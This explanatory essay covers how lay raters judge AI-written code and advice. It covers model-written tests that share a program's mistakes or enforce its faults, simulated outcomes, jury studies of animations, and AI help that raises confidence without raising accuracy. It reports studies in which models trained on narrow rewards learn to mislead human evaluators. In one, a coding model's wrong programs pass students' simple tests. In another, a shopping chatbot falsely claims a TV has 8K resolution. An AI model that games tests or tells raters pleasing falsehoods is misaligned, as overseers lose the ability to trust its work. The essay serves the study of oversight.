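Here h is the share of cases in which the tester expects a yes, and t is the share in which the answer is yes. The chance of exposing an error is z⁺ for a positive test and z⁻ for a negative test. If t and h are equal, the first two terms cancel, and z⁺ is (1 − h)/h times z⁻. In the shop, h is 0.2, so the ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4. Positive tests have the advantage whenever h is below one half. Klayman and Ha argue that this is common, because people usually investigate things that are true of a minority of cases, such as having a particular disease, and their guesses tend to cover about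 the right number of cases.

However, the two kinds of test expose different errors. Positive tests cannot reveal the weight fault, because a heavy parcel never qualifies for free delivery. Klayman and Ha accept that the choice between them should depend partly on which error is worse. With a serious communicable disease, for example, they recommend examining people who tested negative, since missing a case is worse than treating a healthy person. The shop owner probably loses more by shipping a heavy parcel free than by charging for delivery on a $50 order, so she has good reason to run some negative tests even though each is less likely to find a fault.

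SWE Atlas found that coding agents' tests rarely check what should not happen, so the model may give the owner little help with this. If she also thinks first of orders that should ship free, she will look for cases the model has already tested, find them and feel reassured. This is an inference from Wason's study, in which students were trying to discover a rule, not to review somebody else's tests.

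A change of wording can lead people to try other cases. Klayman and Ha describe a version of Wason's task in which Tweney and colleagues called every increasing set "DAX" and every other set "MED", instead of saying that a set did or did not fit the rule. Participants treated these as two separate rules, tried examples of each, and were much more successful. The shop owner could similarly ask which orders should have a delivery charge, instead of treating them as whatever is left after the free ones. A heavy parcel would then be an example of what she was looking for.

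## Tests that are not independent of the answer

Suppose the shop owner does think of heavy parcels and asks the model for a corrected program with a test of the weight limit. The model may apply the 20 kg limit to each item instead of the whole parcel, so that its program ships a parcel with two 15 kg items free. If it writes the test from the same reading, the expected result for that parcel will also be free shipping, so the test will pass and the gap will seem closed.

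Tests that are not independent of the answer violate the third premise, that the tests do not share the answer's mistakes. One model may misread the task and write both the answer and the tests from that misreading. Or someone may have trained the model, or selected the answer, to pass the kind of test that raters use. In either case, the rater sees the same passing tests as she would for a correct program.

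### Five passes that are worth one

Suppose that 60 of every 100 programs are right, that right programs always pass, and that a wrong program has a 50% chance of passing each of five tests. If the tests are independent of one another, each one removes half of the remaining wrong programs, so their number falls from 40 to 20, 10, 5, 2.5 and then 1.25. Of the 61.25 programs that pass all five tests, 60 are right, or about 98%.

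If every program either passes all five tests or fails all five, perhaps because the tests all depend on the same reading of the weight limit, the first test removes 20 wrong programs and the other four remove none. Of the 80 programs that pass, 60 are right, or 75%. Five independent passes would raise the odds that a program is right from 1.5 to 1.5 × 2⁵ = 48, but these five passes raise them only to 1.5 × 2 = 3.

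A rater who counts passing tests is using the first calculation when the second applies. She expects about 2 of every 100 programs she accepts to be wrong, but 25 of them are wrong.

Most test suites probably fall between these extremes. The middle column of the next table assumes that a fifth of the wrong programs share a misreading with the tests and therefore pass all of them. The other wrong programs pass each test independently with a probability of 0.375, which keeps the average pass rate for all wrong programs at one half.

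| Tests passed | All tests independent | One fifth of wrong programs share the tests' misreading | All tests stand or fall together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 86% | 83% | 75% |
| 5 | 98% | 88% | 75% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 88% | 75% |

Even if only 8 of the 40 wrong programs share the model's misreading, going from 5 tests to 20 barely raises the probability that a passing program is correct. Those 8 will pass any test the model writes from that misreading, so adding more such tests can't raise the probability above 60/68, or about 88%. One test from somebody who reads the rule correctly could raise it more than the 15 extra tests do.

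Assuming that correct programs always pass is also generous, because a correct program would fail the test that expects "free" for the two 15 kg items.

### Expected results that follow the code

A model that understands the task can still write a wrong expected result by taking it from the program. Many tools make this more likely by showing the model the code. *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025), a review, finds that 75% of the approaches it covers for generating expected results give the model the program under test, and 30% give it a specification.

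Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, examined how much the code influences a model's judgment. They showed four models a test and a Java function, sometimes with a planted fault, and asked whether the test's expected result was correct. When it was correct and the models saw the most context, GPT-4o-mini recognised this 60.3% of the time with sound code and 46.6% of the time with faulty code. Accuracy for the other three models fell by about 7 to 16 percentage points.

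The models also apparently inferred part of the intended behaviour from the developers' wording. When Konstantinou and colleagues replaced descriptive names in tests with labels such as "test0" and "var0", accuracy fell by up to 15.4 points. They had the models write expected results themselves only for correct code, so that part of the study could not measure how often a model copies a fault from the code.

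In *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had 11 models write tests for three sets of programming problems. The table shows how many of the tests were accurate, meaning that a correct program passed them.

| What the model saw | Accurate tests |
|---|---|
| Task description only | about 72% |
| Task description and correct code | 73.9% |
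| Task description and incorrect code | 47.1% |
| Correct code only | 62.3% |
| Incorrect code only | about 47% |

Giving the model correct code along with the description improved its tests only slightly, while giving it incorrect code made them much worse. A tool that checks a new program cannot determine beforehand whether the code is correct, so withholding the code from the model is safer.

Some of the damage came from tests that expected the faulty behavior. Incorrect programs passed 34.8% of the tests that models wrote from those programs alone, compared with 26.3% of those written from correct code. But correct programs still passed more of the tests written from incorrect code (about 47%) than the incorrect programs did, so tests that exposed the fault outnumbered tests that required it.

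Huang and colleagues found that incorrect code lowered test accuracy by an average of 17.1 points when it came from elsewhere, but by only 8.5 points when the model had written it, which complicates the idea that a model's own code is especially likely to skew its tests. The results behind these averages varied widely, and some models wrote more accurate tests from their own incorrect code than from their own correct code. The comparison may also miss misreadings that affect both the code and the tests, because a model that has misunderstood the task can write wrong tests whichever program it is shown.

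### Writing the code first and the tests second

People often ask a coding assistant for a program and then, in the same conversation, for tests of it. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, simulated this with five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. They asked each model for tests in a conversation that already contained a faulty program as the model's own reply. For comparison, they asked the same model for tests in a new conversation that contained only the task description.

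A fault counted as detected only if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one. Tests based on the faulty program detected about 14% of the faults, while tests based on the description alone detected about 25%. Every model did better with the description alone, by 7.9 to 17.7 percentage points.

Both rates are low partly because the researchers chose subtle faults. They left out programs that failed more than half of the reference tests, and for each task they kept the program that failed the fewest. For faults this subtle, a pass is weak evidence with either kind of test. If correct programs always passed, and incorrect ones passed whenever no test detected the fault, a pass would raise the probability that a program is correct from 60% to about 64% with tests written after the code, and to about 67% with tests written from the description.

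Tests written from both the code and the task description detected only 1.9 percentage points more faults than tests from the code alone, and 13.2 points fewer than tests from the description alone. Asking the models to reason step by step or to check their own tests did not close the gap.

Test count and line coverage, the usual signs of thorough testing, were misleading. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests when it saw the code and had to check its tests, compared with 4,374 from the description alone. The larger set also covered slightly more of the code's lines (97.8% compared with 97.3%), but its fault detection rate was 7.6 percentage points lower.

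Konstantinou and colleagues suspect that the expected results explain the difference. In many cases, tests written from the description made the faulty program misbehave less frequently than the other tests, yet they detected more faults. This fits the idea that a model that has seen the code is more likely to write down the faulty output as correct, but the researchers did not directly check whether the expected results were correct.

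Even when the researchers deliberately made the descriptions vaguer for one set of problems, tests written from the description alone detected 10.6 to 14.0 percentage points more faults on average than tests written from both the code and the description. Hiding the code stops the model from copying a fault into its tests, but the same model can still misread the task both when it writes the code and when it writes the tests. The experiment cannot show how many of the undetected faults were due to such misreadings and how many to poorly chosen inputs.

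A good specification does not completely solve the problem either. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), tests detected at most about 30% of the faults in model-written code, even when their inputs triggered the faults and their expected results were based on an explicit description of the intended behaviour. The researchers had filtered out the easy faults.

*LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) reports a much better result. Model-written tests detected 69% of 29 real faults in Python projects, while human-written tests detected 17.2%. However, the models had retrieved information about the project, the human-written tests were general-purpose, and the study concerns testing when a developer fixes a known bug. Model-written tests can therefore be very useful with the right context, but a rater with a new program usually doesn't know where its faults are.

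### Keeping only the tests that pass

Many test generators revise or discard any test that the current program fails. This makes sense for a program that is known to work, because the tests will show whether a later change breaks it. But if nobody has checked the program, this practice removes the tests that could expose a fault.

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured the effect on 145 past changes to three widely used Python projects. They planted small faults that the projects' own tests missed. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote tests from the faulty code and had up to six turns to make them pass. The researchers ran each test on the faulty code and the original, and kept the failing tests that an ordinary tool would have discarded.

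| What the test did | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revealed the fault: failed on the faulty code, passed on the original | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Enforced the fault: passed on the faulty code, failed on the original | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Passed on both | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Failed on both | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

An ordinary tool would keep only the tests in the second and third rows, so the user would see only passes. About 21% of these tests enforced the fault in SciPy, 11% in Qiskit and 29% in pandas, and none revealed it. If a tool can always produce a passing set of tests, whether the program is right or wrong, a pass is no evidence that the program is right.

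The faults were detectable, because the researchers included a fault only if a model that saw both the original and the faulty code had written a test that exposed it. There were 3.5 to 6.5 times as many enforcing tests as revealing ones, whereas in Huang and colleagues' experiment revealing tests were more common. The revisions probably explain much of this difference, although the programs and models also differed.

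In one SciPy case, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary call to the function produced an error. The generated test required that error. Depending on the project, between 37% and 57% of the tests that enforced a planted fault expected an error in this way. A lay rater might well object to such a test if she read it in plain words, though this is an inference. A pass/fail report would not show her what the test required.

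Enforcing tests can also cause false rejections later. If someone corrects the fault, the test fails, and a rater who trusts it will conclude that the correction broke the program. Charoosaei and colleagues reinserted each fault into later versions of the project and found that 83 to 91% of the enforcing tests still required the fault at the end of the period they studied. Developers' own tests would have exposed the fault at some point in 36.3% of cases for SciPy, but only 7.6% for pandas and 6.1% for Qiskit.

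The exact rates may not carry over to other settings. Small planted faults may differ from the mistakes models make, the researchers chose changes that existing tests did not fully cover, and they used only one model to write the tests. The rate for SciPy is especially imprecise, with a 95% interval of 8.4 to 26.2%.

### Revising the program until it passes

A tool can also keep the same tests and generate new programs until one passes, which makes even five fully independent tests much less useful. A wrong program has a 1 in 32 chance of passing all five by luck. Suppose the tool makes up to 32 independent attempts and shows the shop owner the first one that passes. If every attempt is wrong, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (31/32)³², or about 64%.

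Suppose the model gets 60 of 100 tasks right on the first attempt and never gets the other 40 right. With one attempt per task, about one wrong program would reach the owner with five passes. With 32 attempts, about 26 would. The probability that a passing program is right falls from 98% to 70%, although the tests are the same and the report looks the same.

The example is simplified, because a tool that revises a program after a failed test often fixes a real fault. A pass is better evidence if the revisions correct the program in general than if they correct it only for the tested inputs. The owner could find out which they do by trying orders the tool did not use, but she can't tell from a report of the final passes how many attempts came before.

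### Training a model on simple tests

Training can have the same effect on a larger scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model to produce answers that get high ratings from people, or high scores from a second model trained to predict those ratings. If raters check programs with a few simple tests, the model can earn high ratings by writing programs that pass simple tests, whether or not the programs are correct.

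Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with ten computer science or electronic engineering students experienced in Python. The students had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. In a pilot study, they had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers therefore trained a small coding model with a reward for passing the two simplest tests of each problem. The correlation between this reward and the students' judgments was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation among the students themselves.

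| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptance rate | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Share of all judgments that were wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Average time per program | 540 seconds | 558 seconds |

Students approved 14.3 percentage points more of the model's programs after it was trained, but the programs were hardly more likely to be correct. Harder problems do not explain the rise in false acceptances, because Wen and colleagues calculated the rates before and after training on problems that the model got wrong both times. Lack of effort does not explain it either, because the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied.

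Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test a student wrote, but after training, some wrong programs passed all three to five of a student's tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the problem's official tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program, which did not pass all the student's tests. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, with more complicated logic and fewer separate functions, so students had to depend more on testing.

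The model had neither written nor seen the students' tests, so they were independent of the program in the ordinary sense. But they resembled the tests used in the reward, and training had favored programs that pass such tests. When the researchers instead rewarded the model for passing all the official tests, its programs became more accurate, and the incorrect ones misled the students far less often. The narrow reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, was therefore the likely cause.

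Nine of the ten students made more errors after the model's training, but with so few people the statistical evidence is modest (p = 0.049). The model was also small by current standards, with about 7 billion parameters, and its reward imitated human testing rather than using actual ratings.

People wrote the tests in this experiment, so we can only infer that raters would make the same mistake with generated tests. This seems plausible if the generated tests resemble the ones developers used in training, since programs could then pass them for the same reason. But generated tests may be more numerous and varied than those a student writes in ten minutes, which would make them harder for a wrong program to pass.

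Later work partly supports the inference. The 2026 experiments by Konstantinou and colleagues and Charoosaei and colleagues show that generated tests often miss faults in the program they accompany, and sometimes pass only if a fault is present. But neither study had raters, so they do not show how much false acceptance would rise. Both studied tests that depend on the code and did not cover programs that training had adapted to the tests.

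Raters may not adjust their confidence when a test is not independent of the answer. Among the scientists O'Brien and colleagues surveyed, confidence in their own evaluation of AI-written code was not reliably associated with how they had checked it. It was more closely related to their confidence in the tool and in themselves. The survey did not ask whether the checks were independent of the code, so it is only indirect evidence.

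Lay raters could be misled more easily than the students in Wen and colleagues' study, who could at least look for faults in the code. If a model writes both the code and the tests, a rater who cannot read code may have no independent check except her own knowledge of what the program should do.

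## Simulated outcomes taken as proof

A rater who knows what a program should do can test it on an input of her own. She can't test advice about a purchase this way, because she learns whether the purchase was wise only after making it. A model can offer her a simulated outcome instead.

A test runs the real program, but a simulated outcome depends on a model of how the world behaves and usually on a model of what the user does. Some evidence falls in between. If an AI model invents a month of orders and runs the real delivery program on them, the owner learns how the program handles those orders, including what it charges, but not whether her customers would place them.

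### A purchase that succeeds only in the simulation

Suppose the shop owner needs a parcel scale. One costs $40 and can weigh parcels up to 10 kg, and another costs $90 and can weigh parcels up to 50 kg. A model recommends the cheaper one and describes a simulated year in which she weighs 600 parcels, labels them all correctly and saves $50. None of the simulated parcels weighs more than 5 kg, so the simulation doesn't show whether the cheaper scale can handle her real parcels.

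In reality, 12 of her parcels a year (2%) weigh more than 10 kg. She has to guess their weight and loses an average of $10 on each, so the cheaper scale costs her $40 + 12 × $10 = $160 in the first year, $70 more than the other scale.

The simulated scale behaves exactly like the real one, but the simulated owner is wrong because she never needs the capacity the cheaper scale lacks. Simulating ten years instead of one would not expose this mistake, because she would still send only small parcels. Both scales succeed in this simulation, so success is no evidence that the cheaper one is good enough.

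The real owner could notice the problem by comparing the simulated parcels' weights with her own records, but only if the account includes those weights. She has nothing to compare if it includes only the result that the simulated owner labelled all 600 parcels correctly.

### When a simulation counts as evidence

A simulated outcome is good evidence only if the simulation's assumptions about the world and the user are sound, nobody has picked the scenarios for their results, and someone has checked the simulator against real outcomes.

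Courts have set similar conditions for the computer reconstructions of accidents and crimes that lawyers show juries. Bennett, Leibman and Fetter (1999), in *Seeing is believing; or is it?*, distinguish animations, which illustrate an event, from simulations, which also calculate it from physical rules. They cite a Massachusetts ruling that a court should admit a simulation only if the computer works properly, the inputs and equations are sufficiently complete and accurate, the other side can examine them, and the relevant scientists generally accept the program. By this standard, a language model's story about a year in the shop is closer to an animation, since it contains no equations to examine.

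A reconstruction based on bad inputs can still look convincing. Norris's *Computer-generated images influence trial results* gives the example of an animated sequence in the trial over the murder of the British student Meredith Kercher. A successful appeal challenged the animation's validity because the animation relied on flawed forensic evidence.

Even with sound assumptions, a simulation can mislead if someone chooses which run to show. Suppose a simulator correctly gives each parcel a 2% chance of being too heavy for the cheaper scale. The chance that a month with 50 parcels has no heavy ones is then 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. If the model simulates five months and shows the owner only the best one, the chance that the owner sees a month with no heavy parcels is 1 − (1 − 0.364)⁵, or about 90%. Bennett and colleagues describe a Louisiana case in which an appeal court agreed that a jury should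 not see a specially made tape "containing only favorable outcomes".

The owner could check the simulator by having it simulate last year and comparing the result with her records. If it produced no heavy parcels and she had sent 12, that would be a clear warning. But passing this check would show only that the simulator predicts parcels well. It could still be wrong about how customers would react to a higher delivery charge, which she may never have tried.

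### The case for showing raters the consequences

Without a simulation, raters have to predict the consequences of advice themselves. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this makes their ratings a poor training signal, because an adviser can earn higher ratings by making raters too optimistic. Training on those ratings then rewards advice that leads to pleasing predictions, whether or not they come true.

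Waiting for real outcomes would avoid the problem, but it would expose people to the harm that bad advice causes. Liang and colleagues therefore propose hindsight simulation, in which a model simulates what the user does and what follows, and the rater sees this before giving a rating. In simplified form, they compare two quantities:

foresight value = Σ b(s | conversation) × U(s)

hindsight value = Σ P(s | simulator's information) × U(s)

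The variable s is a possible state of the world, such as one in which a television has the resolution the buyer needs, and U(s) is how well the user would fare in that state. The weight b is how likely the user thinks s is after talking to the adviser, and P is the probability of s in the simulator. An adviser can raise the foresight value by changing what the user believes, but its wording cannot change P if the simulator never receives the conversation as input.

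Liang and colleagues tested the idea with chatbots for shopping and for recommending restaurants and online courses. In the shopping version, the chatbot knew the prices and features of three products, and a customer with a particular requirement had to ask about them. The customer talked to the chatbots of two stores, decided what to buy from each, and then chose the store with the better service. With immediate feedback, the customer made this choice before learning anything more. With the main form of hindsight feedback, the customer first learned whether the purchase met the requirement.

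A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated both the customers and the outcomes. For each type of advice, the researchers collected 11,000 such comparisons and used them to train two smaller models as chatbots. They scored each decision by its "true utility", which was −1 if the product did not meet the requirement and 0 if the customer bought nothing. Otherwise, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, with a maximum of 1.

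One chatbot trained on immediate feedback received an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its average true utility was −0.71. When it was trained with hindsight instead, its average rating was lower, at 0.41, but its true utility was higher, at 0.18. In one conversation, a customer wanted the cheapest television with 8K resolution. A chatbot trained on immediate feedback recommended a $1,010 set and claimed it had 8K resolution, although the product data did not specify this. A chatbot trained with hindsight correctly recommended a $1,438 set.

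### What 200 shoppers noticed

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people in the United States use the chatbots. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website for online studies, and screened them by their record in earlier studies, not for expertise. Each person took part in one of ten shopping scenarios, with a chatbot trained either on immediate feedback or with hindsight.

Participants received a requirement, asked about features or prices, decided whether to buy, and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

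| Average result | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

Participants were about equally satisfied with the two chatbots at first, even though one led to much worse purchases. Their first ratings correlated significantly with true utility for the hindsight-trained chatbot but not for the worse one. This is good evidence for the first half of the argument, that lay people can fail to mark down bad advice when they do not know its consequences.

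The study provides much less evidence about how people treat a simulated outcome. Buyers apparently learned from the product data whether the item met the requirement, so they never had to decide whether to believe a prediction. In the main training experiments, the same language model simulated the outcomes and gave the feedback, so no person judged them. Neither part of the study shows how people would respond to a wrong simulation.

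Liang and colleagues checked whether their simulated customers behaved like people. In ten scenarios with 30 participants each, the language model always chose the same store as most participants, and its actions matched theirs 95% of the time. Ten scenarios are too few to establish near-perfect agreement, because the true rate of agreement with the majority could be as low as about 74% at the 95% confidence level. The check also covered only the simulated customers' choices, not the accuracy of the simulated outcomes.

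### If the simulator is wrong

An adviser rated on simulated outcomes can earn high ratings by recommending whatever the simulator wrongly favours. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator gives the adviser no incentive to distort what the rater sees, because the simulator's errors do not depend on the adviser's words. They are right about wording, but the adviser's recommendation can still change the simulated outcome by changing what the user buys.

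The table compares the first-year cost a rater would expect for each of the two scales, depending on what she relies on.

| What the rater relies on | $40 scale | $90 scale | Scale that looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| The adviser's claim that the $40 scale can weigh everything she sends | $40 | $90 | $40 scale |
| A simulation in which 2% of parcels are heavy | $160 | $90 | $90 scale |
| A simulation in which no parcels are heavy | $40 | $90 | $40 scale |

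The faulty simulation leads to the same bad purchase as the false claim, although the adviser did not influence the simulation. If developers trained the adviser on ratings from such simulations, it would learn to recommend the cheaper scale and could do so in honest language.

An inexact simulator can still rank options correctly, however. In this example, the $90 scale is the better choice as long as more than about 0.8% of parcels are heavy. A simulator set to 1% instead of 2% would underestimate the losses by half but rank the scales in the right order.

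This may help explain why a weaker simulator worked fairly well for Liang and colleagues. When they replaced the large model with the chatbot's own, smaller one, the simulated outcomes were less accurate, but true utility after training was still 0.12, compared with 0.18 with the large model and −0.71 with immediate feedback. The simulator's task was easy, though, because it mainly had to determine whether a product had a listed feature. Predicting a year of parcels leaves more room for errors that consistently favour one choice.

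The adviser and the simulator can also share a mistake, as a program and its tests can. If both wrongly assume that small shops send only small parcels, the adviser will recommend the cheaper scale and the simulation will support it. Rating in hindsight gives the adviser one less reason to mislead the rater, but it does not correct a shared error.

The argument also requires that the simulator not see the conversation. This condition is not met when a person asks a chatbot for advice and then asks the same chatbot what would happen if she followed it. The chatbot's earlier claims are still in the conversation when it writes the simulation, and it may repeat them as simulated events. Konstantinou and colleagues similarly found that model-generated tests detected fewer faults when the model could see the program.

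Even an accurate simulation can leave out something the rater needs. Liang and colleagues describe a customer who wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The hindsight-trained chatbot said that only the $950 model had them, although a $770 model did too, and the customer bought the $950 one. In hindsight, the customer could confirm that it had adjustable racks, but would not learn that a cheaper model also had them. The true utility was 770/950, or about 0.81, so the harm was modest, but the customer had no reason to complain about the omission.

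Events after the end of a simulation are missing too. Liang and colleagues prove that this error shrinks as the simulation looks further ahead. When they compare two advisers, the events they leave out can change the difference in value by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

N is the number of simulated steps, γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before, and r_max and r_min are the best and worst results in one step. If each step is a month, γ is 0.9 and results range from 0 to 1, the largest possible difference over all time is 10. Stopping after 12 months can change the difference by up to about 2.5, and stopping after 48 months by up to about 0.06. But the proof assumes the simulated events are right, so if a simulator leaves out heavy parcels, running it for 48 months instead of 12 doesn't make it more accurate about them.

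### Computer animations in mock trials

The jury experiments provide the closest evidence on how lay people respond to simulations, because jurors, like people who receive AI advice, have to judge an event they did not see, using a reconstruction that somebody made to support a conclusion. Applying those findings to model-written forecasts is an inference. Neither the jury researchers nor Liang and colleagues measured how often a simulated outcome leads people to accept wrong AI advice.

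*The influence of computer generated animations on juror decision making* (Norris, 2014) describes a 1997 study by Saul Kassin and Megan Dunn as one of the earliest and most cited on the subject. Mock jurors had to decide whether a person who died at the foot of a building had fallen or jumped. The body lay either 5 to 10 feet or 20 to 25 feet from the building. An animation that matched this physical evidence helped the jurors judge correctly, but one that contradicted it misled them. Norris adds that the jurors poorly understood how falling objects move, so they would have had trouble noticing the contradiction.

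Rempel and Burke (2023), in *Technology on trial*, obtained a similar result with 238 undergraduates who read the transcript of a fictitious murder trial. The defendant's testimony was presented alone, with a still image, or with a computer animation of his version of events. His testimony agreed with the other evidence for some students but not for others. The odds of acquittal were about five times higher with the animation, whether or not the testimony fitted the evidence. If 30% of jurors would otherwise have acquitted him, an effect of this size would raise the figure to about 69%.

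If simulated outcomes persuaded raters equally whether the outcomes were right or wrong, raters would accept more good advice and more bad advice. In signal detection terms, the simulations would shift raters' criterion without changing their sensitivity.

Bennett and colleagues found no such effect in a more realistic trial. They based a four-hour video on a real case in which a 16-year-old driver pulled out in front of a delivery truck. In one version, the driver's expert witness showed seven computer simulations, lasting about two minutes in total. Some showed the truck going slower, and at 40 miles per hour it missed the car by about 62 feet. In the other version, the expert gave the same conclusions using an aerial photograph and a chart.

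In the first experiment, 525 students formed 83 juries and divided the fault among the driver, the truck company and the state. In the second, 104 students decided individually, right after the expert's testimony, so that later evidence could not weaken the effect.

| Average share of fault assigned to the truck company | With simulations | Without simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 83 juries, after the whole trial | 17.2% | 21.2% |
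| 104 individuals, straight after the expert | 43.2% | 39.1% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, although the individuals rated the simulations as high-quality evidence. The reported statistics do not rule out a moderate effect, since the true difference among individuals could be from about 6 percentage points in the company's favour to 14 points against it.

In this experiment, the expert also told the control group that the simulations showed a 62-foot miss. The comparison tests whether an animation is more persuasive than a description of the same result, not whether people give too much weight to the result itself. A rater who reads that 600 parcels went out without a problem may find that claim persuasive without any animation.

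In 2006, Dunn, Peter Salovey and Neal Feigenson published *The Jury Persuaded (and Not)*, a study with mixed results. According to Norris, they concluded from earlier research that animations may affect verdicts, but that little was known about why or when. Other experiments in his review suggest that an animation's camera angle and colours can also change people's judgments. In some cases, people may therefore be responding to how a simulation looks as well as what it shows.

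Animations can also distort how people judge past decisions. The University of Illinois describes research by the psychologist Neal Roese and colleagues on hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once one knows it happened. According to Roese, a computer animation adds its own bias and makes people more likely to impose harsh penalties. Such biases could distort hindsight ratings. Suppose a purchase would turn out well in nine out of ten possible futures, but a rater sees only the one in which it fails. She may blame the adviser for an unlikely failure and reject good advice. Showing her several randomly chosen outcomes would give a fairer picture.

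Psychologists who study juries have proposed that jurors arrange the evidence into a story and judge how complete and plausible it is. A simulated outcome is already a story. The account of the owner's year with the cheaper scale has a beginning, a sequence of events and a happy ending, and it shows no sign that heavy parcels have been left out.

Bennett and colleagues offer a related explanation for their result. Most of their students could drive, so they could picture the accident from the expert's description without the simulations. The researchers expect computer graphics to matter more when the subject is outside jurors' experience. Non-expert raters often judge subjects outside their own experience too. In court, the other side can question the expert about the simulation's assumptions, but a rater shown a model's simulated outcome usually has to think of those questions herself.

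## When assistance raises confidence more than accuracy

A rater who knows she is unsure can ask for a second opinion or wait before acting on an answer. She loses this protection if assistance makes her more confident but no more accurate. Researchers have to record both confidence and accuracy to detect this, but some of the best experiments on assisted rating report only accuracy.

Readers can rarely calculate the confidence gap (average stated confidence minus the share of correct judgments), even from studies that report both confidence and accuracy, because raters state their confidence on a scale such as 1 to 5 rather than as a percentage. These studies can show whether confidence and accuracy moved together, but not how far apart they were.

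### News articles judged twice

Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *The Explanation Makes Sense*, asked 124 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge the political leaning of short excerpts from US news articles. Each person read three articles, labelled each one left, center or right, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then saw the label that the language model GPT-4o had given the article, with an explanation of one sentence or three bullet points, and judged the article again.

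An article's political leaning has no objectively correct label, so the researchers used the leaning that AllSides, a website that rates media bias, assigns to the article's publisher. Two trained annotators who judged the same articles matched this reference 90% and 82% of the time, so it is a reasonable but imperfect standard.

| | Before seeing the AI's label | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence, out of 7 | 5.29 | 5.75 |
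| Judgments that matched the reference, out of 372 | 173 (47%) | 173 (47%) |
| Matches when the AI's label was the reference label, out of 184 | 125 (68%) | 140 (76%) |
| Matches when the AI's label was a different one, out of 188 | 48 (26%) | 33 (18%) |

Participants' judgments matched the reference 15 more times on articles where the AI's label matched it, and 15 fewer times on the others. Their confidence rose by 0.46 points on the first group and 0.45 points on the second. Overall, they became more confident but no more accurate, and the increase in confidence did not show which judgments had improved.

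The study had no group that judged the articles twice without help, so some of the rise in confidence may have come from rereading the excerpt. GPT-4o matched the reference for only 49% of the judgments, hardly more often than the participants did on their own. With a more accurate AI, participants might have gained accuracy as well as confidence.

### Puzzles answered in three stages

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) revealed an AI's answer and its explanation one at a time to separate their effects. Twenty-seven master's students in science and technology subjects solved up to 16 visual puzzles by working out which panel completed a pattern. They earned money for every correct answer and knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past. The explanation was either a written rationale or a heatmap, which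 colours the parts of the image that most affected the AI's answer.

| Stage | Correct answers | Average confidence, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before any help | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Students became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, but no more confident. When they then saw its explanation, their confidence rose without any further gain in accuracy, and they were no better at noticing the AI's mistakes. In a further analysis of 206 trials, students were right about 34% of the time when the AI was wrong, both before and after they saw the explanation.

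Over all three stages, however, accuracy rose by nearly 12 percentage points and confidence by only 0.15 points on the 1-to-5 scale. A crude conversion that treats 1 as 0% and 5 as 100% puts confidence above accuracy by about 30 percentage points before any help, 15 after the AI's answer and 21 after the explanation. On this reading, the answer reduced students' overconfidence and the explanation then brought some of it back, though they remained less overconfident than before any help.

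Explanations can also improve accuracy. Cohen and colleagues gave 80 other students logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, chosen so that the AI was right on 60% of them. Students who saw only the AI's answer were right 48.5% of the time, while those who also saw a written explanation from ChatGPT-5 were right 72.5%. They followed more of the AI's correct answers (89.2% compared with 62.5%) and corrected more of its wrong ones (47.5% compared with 27.5%).

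The difference may arise because a reader can compare a written argument directly with a written question, but must first turn a written account of a visual pattern back into shapes. The two experiments also used different AI models, which may have contributed. For the LSAT questions, the study reports students' ratings of the explanations' clarity and of their own understanding and trust, but not their confidence in their answers. It therefore shows that explanations can help, but not whether confidence rose in proportion.

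### Fact-checking with nine kinds of help

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, has the most detailed comparison of different kinds of assistance. Its raters came from Prolific and were screened for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking, which makes them closer to lay raters than the programmers in most studies of generated tests.

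The raters judged whether sentences from answers by Google's Gemini chatbot were accurate, and they could search the web. The 1,918 sentences came from real use of the chatbot, and specially trained fact-checkers had supplied the reference labels. Without assistance, the Prolific raters were right 75.1% of the time.

An AI fact-checker based on Gemini 1.5 Pro was right 87.7% of the time. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained what they implied for each claim, and gave a verdict. It ran 50 times on each sentence, and its confidence score was the share of usable runs that reached the most common verdict.

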